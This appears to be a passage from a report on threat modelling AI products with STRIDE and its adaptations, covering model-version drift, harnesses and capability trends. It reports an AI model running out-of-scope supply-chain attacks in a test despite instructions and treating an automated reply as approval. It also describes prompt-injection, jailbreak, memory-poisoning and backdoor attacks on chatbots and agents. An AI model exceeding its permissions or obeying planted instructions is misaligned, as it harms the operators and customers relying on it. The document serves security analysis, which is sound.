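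AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. Both checkpoints have the same name, and a STRIDE diagram would show either one as the same circle.

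Each checkpoint had only ten runs, so the difference could be due to chance. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, the newer checkpoint would still have had six or more about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes chance a less likely explanation. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May post, but a difference of one run shows very little.

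The comparison also doesn't show that a product changed after customers received it, because AISI tested the first checkpoint before deployment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, and says that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing received the stronger one. It adds that some people who thought Mythos Preview was barely better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version. A company that looks up published scores for the model it rents could likewise rely on results for a different version.

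Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to the customer's situation. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a model name that OpenAI can point at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It also criticises this and similar studies for not stating the smallest change their tests could detect.

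### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. It gave both versions of each model the same prompts and kept the randomness low.

GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered only yes or no.

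Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had found only a change in the model's behaviour, which is different from its capability. The study's first version tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but every number it used was prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing.

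The revised paper, which gives the figures above, uses equal numbers of primes and composites. Its June results support the critics, because GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite and so got about half of them right. The two accounts still conflict about March, because a model that always guessed "prime" could not score 84% on a balanced test. This may be because the critics left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, most of which have a small factor that even a careless check would find.

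The criticism about format is stronger for the programming test. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent the answers straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. By June the model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped the judge from running it. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%, so GPT-4 had apparently become better at programming.

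Changes in format can still matter for security. If the shop's assistant started adding formatting marks to its refund requests, the refund service might reject all of them. Customers would lose access to refunds, which STRIDE counts as denial of service, even though the new checkpoint was more capable.

Another test used a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer questions it should refuse. GPT-4 answered 78% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate fell from 100% to 96%. An update can therefore also make a threat less likely to succeed.

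Chen and colleagues also checked how much of a change might be random. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Most of the 27% therefore came from the update. This comparison separates nondeterminism from change over time, two problems that many critics of STRIDE treat as one.

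### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Members of the public solved all of the games in controlled tests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, attributes the difference between the two scores mainly to the harness (the software around the model) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

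The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results make a fairer comparison possible:

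| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The new harness adds 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 45 at high effort. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but makes little difference in the new one. An operator therefore cannot assume that a setting will have the same effect after the harness changes. The new harness also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

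A detailed data flow diagram would show the preserved reasoning as a data store, so the change of harness is structural, whereas a change in reasoning effort affects only competence.

People easily credit the model with gains that came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Replacing Sol with Astra therefore added about 55 points, and changing the harness added about 37 more, although the second gain had less room because scores cannot exceed 100%.

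These figures do not apply directly to other work. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. An AI shop assistant whose conversations last three messages would probably gain little from handling long conversations better.

### Enhancements measured in training compute

A better harness for playing games is hard to compare with a better prompt for solving equations, because the tests use different scales. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of extra training computation that would have been needed to achieve the same improvement.

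Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation *C* scores *p* on a benchmark, and that the same model scores *p*\* once somebody has given it a tool or a better prompt. Let *C*′ be the computation needed to train an unenhanced model that scores *p*\*. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as using five times the training computation. Both models should use their training computation as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the ratio would partly reflect wasted computation.

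One example is Toolformer, a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3, which is some 26 times its size, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth as much computation as the original training.

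Four of the enhancements they reviewed show how differently such gains appear in a STRIDE diagram:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on three kinds of question | Unchanged | Structural |
| An agent that divides up tasks and keeps a memory | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher | Structural, if the team draws the memory |
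| A prompt to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher | Competence |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | Unchanged | Competence |

The changes in the last two rows add nothing to a diagram, yet on some tests they improve performance as much as new tools do. The fine-tuning in this case cost about a tenth as much as the original training, but fine-tuning usually cost less than a hundredth as much, so operators can often afford to do it themselves.

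Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments, often obtained only a lower bound, and say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Each gain is also specific to a benchmark. A 67-fold gain in mathematics does not make a model better at anything else, whereas extra training usually improves many abilities. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" and put protections in place before a model reaches a hazardous level, since later enhancements might take it there.

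The enhancements are from 2023 or earlier, but AISI has found a similar effect in recent agents. In its tests of Mythos Preview, each run could use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI wrote on its blog in 2026 that raising the limits on computation changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An operator who raises a spending limit may therefore also make the agent more capable.

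### Replacing a model with its successor

A company that rents its model will probably see the largest change when it moves to the supplier's next model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's September 2026 comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated security test. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, against software outside the test's scope. A pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

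For the test, AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses in the public product to block such activity. The test ran entirely in a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation because the model may have behaved differently if it noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

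Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A team that lists "the agent asks before acting" as a defence should check whether a person or an automated system answers.

The rates combine ability with inclination, because a model that never tries an attack and one that tries and fails both score zero. OpenAI says in its safety overview that, across its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, since the tests were different. A team cannot use either result to determine whether Astra will stay within its permissions in a particular product.

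Other tests measure ability more directly. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security, asks models to attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite.

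AISI published a further comparison in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never did. Specialists in testing these models were wrong about what they could do only a few months ahead, so a product team should be careful about writing that an attack is beyond its agent's capabilities.

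The two Astra models have the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Once a model always succeeds, its success rate cannot reflect further improvements, even if they make an attack much cheaper.

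AISI's test was easier than a real intrusion. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, had no security staff responding to the attack, and turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

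Even so, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. The advice is about outside attackers, but a company that has installed one of these models in its own systems has another reason to follow it.

### Time horizons and the yearly review

Comparing two models shows how much capabilities changed between them, but a team deciding how often to repeat its analysis also needs to know how quickly such changes follow each other. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures this with a time horizon. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability, such as 50% or 80%. The length refers to the person's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour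 task in minutes.

AISI uses the same method for security tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it becomes eight times as long in a year. An agent that could handle 16-minute tasks when the team signed off the threat model might handle tasks of just over two hours by the next yearly review, provided that the supplier kept the agent up to date with the leading models.

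The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and AISI gives several estimates of it. The first two rows below come from AISI's own security tasks, and the last two from its analysis of METR's data on software tasks since late 2024. All use the 80% standard.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
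| Security tasks, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| Software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Within three months, AISI revised its estimate of AI progress on security tasks enough to double the growth expected over a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both the original and revised trends, and AISI could not say whether their results reflected a further change in trend.

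Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they were too easy to show at what task length it would begin to fail. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the measured horizons understate what they can do.

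The factor of eight in task length describes the best models available, and it does not imply eight times as many threats or eight times as much damage. Any one product changes in jumps. If the shop keeps the same checkpoint and scaffold for a year, its assistant's horizon does not grow. If it then moves to the newest model, the assistant gains the whole year's growth in a day. A review three months before the move would have found nothing new, and the next might be nine months after it.

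### From a benchmark to one product

None of these tests includes a refund service. A model with a longer time horizon is probably more likely to find the flaw in the shop's refunds, but an analyst can't tell from a benchmark score whether it will, or whether the shop has since fixed the flaw.

Averages can also hide important changes. Irregular's figures rose by 49 points for easy challenges and by 15 for medium ones, and stayed at zero for the most difficult. On a medical exam that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but about one answer in eight was different. The June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones.

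A decline in capability can also be unsafe. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed simple formatting instructions about as well in June as in March when given one at a time. When it had to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, its performance dropped by 24% between those months. The shop might have told its assistant to answer questions about an order and leave out anything that reveals a customer's illness. A checkpoint that is worse at following two instructions together could answer the question but fail to leave out the illness, and the relative who shares the account would learn of it without any medical knowledge.

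## How STRIDE has been adapted to machine learning and AI agents

Since 2019, security engineers and researchers have published several versions of STRIDE for AI, and some have proposed other methods to supplement or replace it. Most of this work adds threats that a product team in 1999 had no reason to consider, such as poisoned training data. It rarely includes a place to record how capable the team thinks its model is. Most of these methods would therefore produce the same results if the shop moved its support assistant to a stronger checkpoint. The clearest exception is a 2026 framework in which the team attacks the running model as part of the analysis.

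### Bringing the training data into the diagram

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) extended Microsoft's threat-modelling practice to products that contain or depend on machine learning. It added review questions and a list of 11 threats to teams' usual process.

The questions are based on a different view of trust boundaries, in which a team should assume that an attacker has already compromised its training data and the data's supplier. The threat model should therefore include the stores that hold this data. Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams trained on unchecked public data. They want a team to know how it would notice tampering, whether it could trace a bad record to where it entered, and whether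 it could restore an earlier version of the model.

Most of the 11 threats come with a severity and a "traditional parallel", which is the closest thing in ordinary software security. The parallels let security engineers and data scientists discuss a threat without learning each other's trade. These are some of them:

| Threat | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An altered input makes the model return the label an attacker wants | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
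| Random noise makes the model return any wrong label | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Poisoned training data makes the model misjudge particular cases | A computer infected with a Trojan | Critical |
| Poisoned training data makes the model worse in general | Denial of service by a logged-in user | Important |
| An attacker reconstructs private training data from the model's answers | Covert information disclosure | Important, or critical for personal data |
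| An attacker copies the model by querying it | Read-only tampering or information disclosure (they add a question mark) | Important if the model has a security role, otherwise moderate |
| An outside firm trains the model and hides a backdoor in it | A compromised supplier or software update | Critical |

The severities depend on the type of attack, and sometimes on how sensitive the data or the model's job is. The model's competence is not a factor, so a change in it would not alter the severities.

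Two other parts of the guidance come closer to addressing capability. Under one heading, Marshall and colleagues tell the team to identify actions its model could take that would harm customers, online or physically. A team that did this for the support assistant would record some of its abilities, and would probably record more after an upgrade, but the team is not told to repeat the exercise when the model changes. The other part describes neural net reprogramming, a threat in which someone uses a crafted query to make a model perform a task its creator did not intend. Their example is a facial recognition service that outsiders use to build a deepfake generator. This threat gets worse as a model becomes able to do more. However, the definition works best for a model with one intended task, which a general-purpose language model lacks.

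Marshall and colleagues expected the guidance to change with the threat landscape. They did not report any evaluation of it.

### Failure modes and a solar power plant

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) start from assets, the things worth protecting, instead of from known attacks. They sort assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, and follow them from data collection to maintenance of the deployed model. They presented an earlier version of the method in 2021 as STRIDE-AI.

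Their procedure borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other manufacturing. The team lists what each asset is supposed to do and notes which of these functions depend on other assets. It then identifies failure modes, which are defects that could impair a function. Finally, a security analyst works out which security property each failure mode violates and uses that to identify the corresponding STRIDE threat.

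Mauri and Damiani redefine the properties for machine learning. Their definition of confidentiality is the most exact. Let *f* be a training set, *e* one of its entries and *r* a random entry. Train one model *F* on *f*, and another model *F*′ on

*f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

The training set is confidential if somebody who observes the trained model can infer no more about any entry than somebody who observes a model trained without that entry. A nearest-neighbour model, which answers each query by looking up the most similar training example, fails this test completely because the training set is part of the model.

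One real system that illustrates the method predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. A device at each plant signs the sensor readings and sends them to the energy company, which adds labels and passes the data to a separate platform to train the model. The stream of training data needs integrity and authenticity, so the analyst considers tampering and spoofing. An attacker could tamper with the data in two ways, by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels. The signatures prevent the first but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the device has signed the readings.

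This finding is useful because the method requires someone to find out how the labelling works. STRIDE per element would also have listed tampering for that data flow, but the analyst would have needed to know this already to see the gap.

It comes close to recording capability too. The team answers questions such as what an asset must not do, what its standard of performance is, and how it could perform an unintended function. The team could write that the support assistant must never request more than the customer paid. But a standard of performance is normally a minimum, and the shop's trouble came from a model that exceeded expectations. In one of their sample answers, Mauri and Damiani also say that a system's requirements must not name a specific type of model. This leaves developers free to choose, but the requirements then stay the same when they choose a stronger model.

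Mauri and Damiani rank the resulting threats with DREAD, using scores from 1 to 10, so a stronger model would change the ranking only if somebody scored the threats again. They say a team should repeat the analysis, because nobody can list every failure of a machine learning system at the first attempt. The team should add failure modes as it learns more about its system and as researchers find new weaknesses. These updates would cover an ability that users discover after release, but Mauri and Damiani do not name any event, such as a new checkpoint, that should prompt an update.

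### A risk score and 150 attacks on a chatbot

The *STRIDE-AI* of May 2026 shares a name with Mauri and Damiani's method but has different authors and does not cite their work. It gives each of the six threat types a new meaning for AI:

| STRIDE | Meaning in the 2026 framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records what users type |
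| Tampering | Poisoning of data or models | Training data contains a hidden trigger |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful answer to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reveal patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs make the model use as much computation as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak gets the model to produce forbidden content |

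Threat modelling has four steps. The team first maps the data flows from the intake of data to the model's answers, and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries", a term the paper leaves undefined. Next it uses the table to list threats at each boundary. It then draws attack trees, and finally chooses defences according to a risk score,

*R* = *L* × *I*

where *L* is likelihood and *I* is impact, each from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means that an attack takes significant resources and nobody has published a tool for it. A likelihood of 5 means that automated tools exist and the attacker needs hardly any expertise. Scores up to 5 are low, 6 to 11 medium, 12 to 19 high, and 20 or more critical.

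These steps belong to a longer assessment that also includes penetration testing. The authors tried it on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. It used Llama-3-8b, a small language model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times, because the model's answers varied. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The authors then stripped the markup from retrieved documents and put markers around each e-mail to show the model that it was only data. After that, 15% of the attacks succeeded. The likelihood went from 4 to 2 while the impact stayed at 5, so the score fell from 20 to 10, or from critical to medium. (The caption of the paper's scoring chart says that only scores above 20 are critical, which would make the original score merely high.)

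The percentages look rounded, since each category had 30 runs and the reported 85% success rate for role-play attacks would mean 25.5 successes. Some rounding would not erase an improvement this large, but the result comes from one model in one sandbox, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

The impact score is harder to accept. In the paper's main example, a malicious e-mail tells the chatbot to make a customer an administrator and print the user database. The chatbot replies that it has done so and prints some user names and passwords. But the description of the system mentions no tool for granting rights and no user database, so the model may have made up its reply. The attack deserves a 5 if the chatbot can really hand over a database, but is only embarrassing if the chatbot is pretending. To score the impact, the team has to know what the model is connected to and what it can do through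 those connections.

Still, this procedure would pick up a change in competence because the team tests the actual model. A new checkpoint could give a different success rate even if the diagram stayed the same. The rate measures how often the model obeys planted instructions, not how much it can achieve once it does. If the shop's stronger assistant resisted most malicious e-mails but carried out the refund fraud perfectly whenever one got through, the success rate would fall while each successful attack lost the shop more money. The prompts were also all hostile, so they would not reveal an assistant that overpays an angry customer on its own initiative. The paper lists continuous testing as future work, and the procedure does not yet require a team to repeat the test after an upgrade.

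### A seventh category, and software that reads the diagram

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category to STRIDE for AI agent-specific attacks, represented by the A at the front of the acronym. The new category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false information in an agent's memory or working text), unsafe use of tools, and interference with the agent's reasoning.

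An analyst could fit most of these attacks into STRIDE's original six categories. A planted instruction that makes the support assistant overpay is tampering under the 1999 memo's definition. Marshall and colleagues compare an attacker's control over a model's answers to elevation of privilege, and the 2026 *STRIDE-AI* also puts prompt injection under that heading. In ASTRIDE, it would go under the extra letter, A. Hernan and colleagues' advice not to argue about labels seems right here. The extra letter is useful as a reminder to consider attacks that analysts might otherwise forget.

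Bandara and colleagues also automated the analysis. Three vision-language models each examine a picture of the system and list the threats, the parts affected and possible defences. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a language model built for reasoning, then merges the three lists into one threat model.

Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 annotated diagrams to train the vision-language models and kept around 200 of them for testing. Training took 27 minutes. The models' error was up to three times as high on diagrams outside the training set as on those inside it, which Bandara and colleagues recognise as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had partly memorised the training examples.

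The rest of the evaluation consists of examples. Before training, one model detected only prompt injection in an agent's diagram. Afterwards it also detected context poisoning and unsafe use of tools, and suggested defences for them. These examples are not enough to support Bandara and colleagues' conclusion that ASTRIDE is accurate. Nearly every diagram of an AI agent shows somewhere that prompt injection could occur, so a model that had learnt to list the same few threats every time would also appear much better. Precision (the share of reported threats that are real) and recall (the share of real threats that are reported) would settle this, but Bandara and colleagues give neither, although they had some 200 labelled diagrams to calculate them from. They compare ASTRIDE with seven earlier frameworks on features rather than results, and count Mauri and Damiani's work twice.

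ASTRIDE works only from the diagram, so it cannot detect a competence change. If the shop ran it again after upgrading the assistant, any difference in the output would come from ASTRIDE's own models. Bandara and colleagues plan to add newer vision-language models, which could change the threat list even if the shop's assistant stayed the same. Automation does make the analysis easier to repeat after a structural change, provided somebody has redrawn the diagram.

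### Seven layers of a network-monitoring agent

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). A team using it divides an agent system into seven layers, looks for threats in each, and considers how problems in one layer could spread to the others.

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built. The agent monitors network traffic, reports suspected attacks to an operator and adjusts some of its own settings.

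| Layer | What it contains in this agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that interprets traffic |
| 2. Data operations | Pipelines that collect and filter network statistics |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Planning logic that calls the detection and analysis modules |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server, its interfaces and the containers it runs in |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Performance logs, measures of anomalies and dashboards |
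| 6. Security and compliance | Authentication, access controls and auditing |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Connections to human operators and other agents |

They assigned ten threats to these layers and scored each one as

*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

where *P* is likelihood, *I* is impact and *E* is exploitability, each from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion, or overloading the agent, got the maximum of 27. Three threats scored 18, four scored 12, and two scored 9. One of the two lowest was knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts information that the agent relies on.

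Zambare and colleagues then tested two of the ten. To overload the agent, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but during the attack it took more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere they describe the interval as about 13 times longer, which would be over 90 seconds. For the poisoning test, they added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the file where the agent keeps its history. The agent then assessed the threat as heavy and recorded traffic for much longer than usual. This produced huge files, slowed detection and used up processor time and memory.

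The second test undermines some of the earlier analysis. Zambare and colleagues had given knowledge base poisoning the lowest score for exploitability, but after the test they call it a low-effort, high-impact attack. Raising exploitability to 3 would increase the threat's score from 9 to 27, tying it for first place. They had also predicted that the poisoning would spread from layer 2 to layers 1 and 3, but the test overloaded the machine, a problem they had assigned to layer 4.

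The layers are not easy to apply consistently. Zambare and colleagues assign the ten threats to layers in two tables, and four of the threats have a different main layer in each. Supply chain compromise, for example, is in layer 6 in one table and layer 2 in the other.

MAESTRO has no entry for how capable the model is. After an upgrade, layer 1 would still contain a language model, and the scores would change only if someone reconsidered them. Layer 5 would be the natural place for capability tests, since it covers monitoring of the agent's performance. In this case study, it contains logs and dashboards that show whether the agent is running well, but not whether it has learnt to do something new.

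The poisoning test shows another way an agent can change after release. The agent's weights, code and diagram stayed the same, but it behaved differently because the contents of its memory had changed.

The Cloud Security Alliance has also announced a new version of the framework, MAESTRO v2.0, which has ten layers in three groups. A team that adopts it may have to reorganise its threat model even if its agent has not changed.

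### Attackers' access and catalogues of attacks

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes a method developed at Intel that separates the analysis of a system from the list of known attacks. The paper discusses capabilities at length, but uses the term for what an attacker can do to an asset, such as read a file, rather than for what the model can do.

They distinguish eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters, and nine capabilities. Four capabilities are degrees of reading, four are degrees of writing, and the last is blocking access. One of the writing capabilities, "contribute", means adding data without being able to read or change the rest. This is unusually important for AI because somebody who emails the support assistant can't see the customer's question or the shop's instructions, but can add text that the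 model reads along with them.

The team records every capability that an attacker could gain over every asset, and calls the result the adversary footprint. Separately, it keeps a knowledge base of attacks, each broken down into the capabilities it requires. An attack is possible if

for every requirement *r* of the attack, some capability *c* in the footprint satisfies *r*

Suppose an advertiser wants to get banned images past an automatic filter. He can plant a backdoor if he can add images that contain a hidden pattern and are labelled as harmless to the filter's training data. The attack works only if he can also add the same pattern to the advertisement he submits.

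The separation saves work. When researchers discover a new attack, the team compares its requirements with the existing footprint instead of analysing the product again. The team can also keep the same knowledge base when the product gains a new tool, and only has to update the footprint.

Public catalogues can supply much of the knowledge base. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, collects tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, drawn from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. It arranges them by stage of attack, from reconnaissance to impact. For each step of an attack, a defender looks for a weakness in the product that would allow it. The attack is relevant if every step could succeed.

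OWASP publishes lists of vulnerabilities in language-model applications and of threats to agents. An overview by Tech Jacks Solutions counts 15 threats to agents and describes a chain of failures that requires no attacker. An agent uses a tool based on made-up information, saves that information to its memory, and passes it on to other agents. *MAESTRO*, a guide based on OWASP's material, presents the seven layers as a complement to OWASP's list. A team can use the layers to decide where to look for threats and the list to check for those that others have already found.

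A catalogue update is different from a change in the system. When MITRE adds a technique, the team learns more about what could happen to the shop's assistant, but the assistant does not change. Giving the assistant a new tool changes the system without updating the catalogue. A competence change appears in neither the catalogue nor the footprint, although the catalogue may later include the new behaviour once somebody has reported it elsewhere.

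This matters less than one might expect for the refund fraud, because a stranger who can e-mail the assistant can contribute to its input and influence its requests, whichever model the shop uses. If the team has put the fraud in its knowledge base, the method marks it as possible from the start, so nobody can dismiss it on the grounds that the first model would lose track of the steps. However, the method does not help the team decide which possible attacks to deal with first. It also starts from an adversary, so it does not cover an assistant that overpays when nobody is attacking it.

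A team could extend the method by recording the model's abilities alongside the attacker's access. The refund fraud might then require both an e-mail to the assistant and a model that can carry out a multi-step plan. A new checkpoint that could carry out such a plan would change the result.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not suggest this, but their method already has a place for something similar. For every component that comes from outside, such as a rented model, the team writes down what it assumes an attacker could have done to the component, and why. Acceptable reasons include the supplier's reputation, records of the component's origin, and wide use and study of the component. The team may reuse these assumptions as long as the reasons are still valid. Hardly anyone has used or studied a new checkpoint on the day it comes out, so a team that followed this rule would have to review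 its assumptions.

### A booking agent that plain STRIDE can handle

Not everyone thinks agents need a new method. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* compares STRIDE and MAESTRO on three versions of an agent that books business flights. Bishop Fox is a security consultancy that sells threat modelling, and the comparison is an illustration of its advice rather than a study.

In the first version, the agent takes an employee's request and looks up approved suppliers and travel profiles in an internal database. It makes no decisions of its own and contacts no outside services. Bishop Fox finds threats in all six STRIDE categories and concludes that STRIDE is enough, because the threats would be much the same if an ordinary program did the job.

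In the second version, the agent can also contact airlines' booking systems, use the company's approval process and read its travel policy. Bishop Fox switches to MAESTRO for this version. The threats it lists include a poisoned policy document that makes the agent prefer the wrong supplier, and a reply from an airline's website containing an instruction to skip the approval step.

The third version uses both methods and adds trust boundaries and people with different intentions. For example, an airline might move part of its price into fees so its ticket looks cheapest, or an honest employee might cause a wrong booking by writing the date in another country's format. Bishop Fox notes that some organisations assume from the start that their own agent is an insider threat.

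The second version changes the system's structure, so STRIDE per element would give the team new cells to consider. It would also help the team ask the right questions about the poisoned policy document and the airline's reply, since both involve tampering with data that the agent reads. For the third version, Bishop Fox itself notes that an agent with permission to alter the approval database is a tampering threat under STRIDE as well as a layer 4 problem under MAESTRO.

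Zambare and colleagues' tests also support this view, although that was not their purpose. Flooding the agent with traffic is denial of service against a process, and editing its history file is tampering with a data store. An analyst with a data flow diagram and the standard table would have considered both.

Bishop Fox's conclusion about the first version holds only as long as the agent behaves like an ordinary program. The consultancy mentions that the agent may have more access to the database than it needs. After an upgrade, the agent may find a use for the extra access, as Fabrikam's did with the salary records. To rely on plain STRIDE, the team should limit the agent's access to what an ordinary program would need. The next model's capabilities would then matter much less.

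### What a framework's own examples can prove

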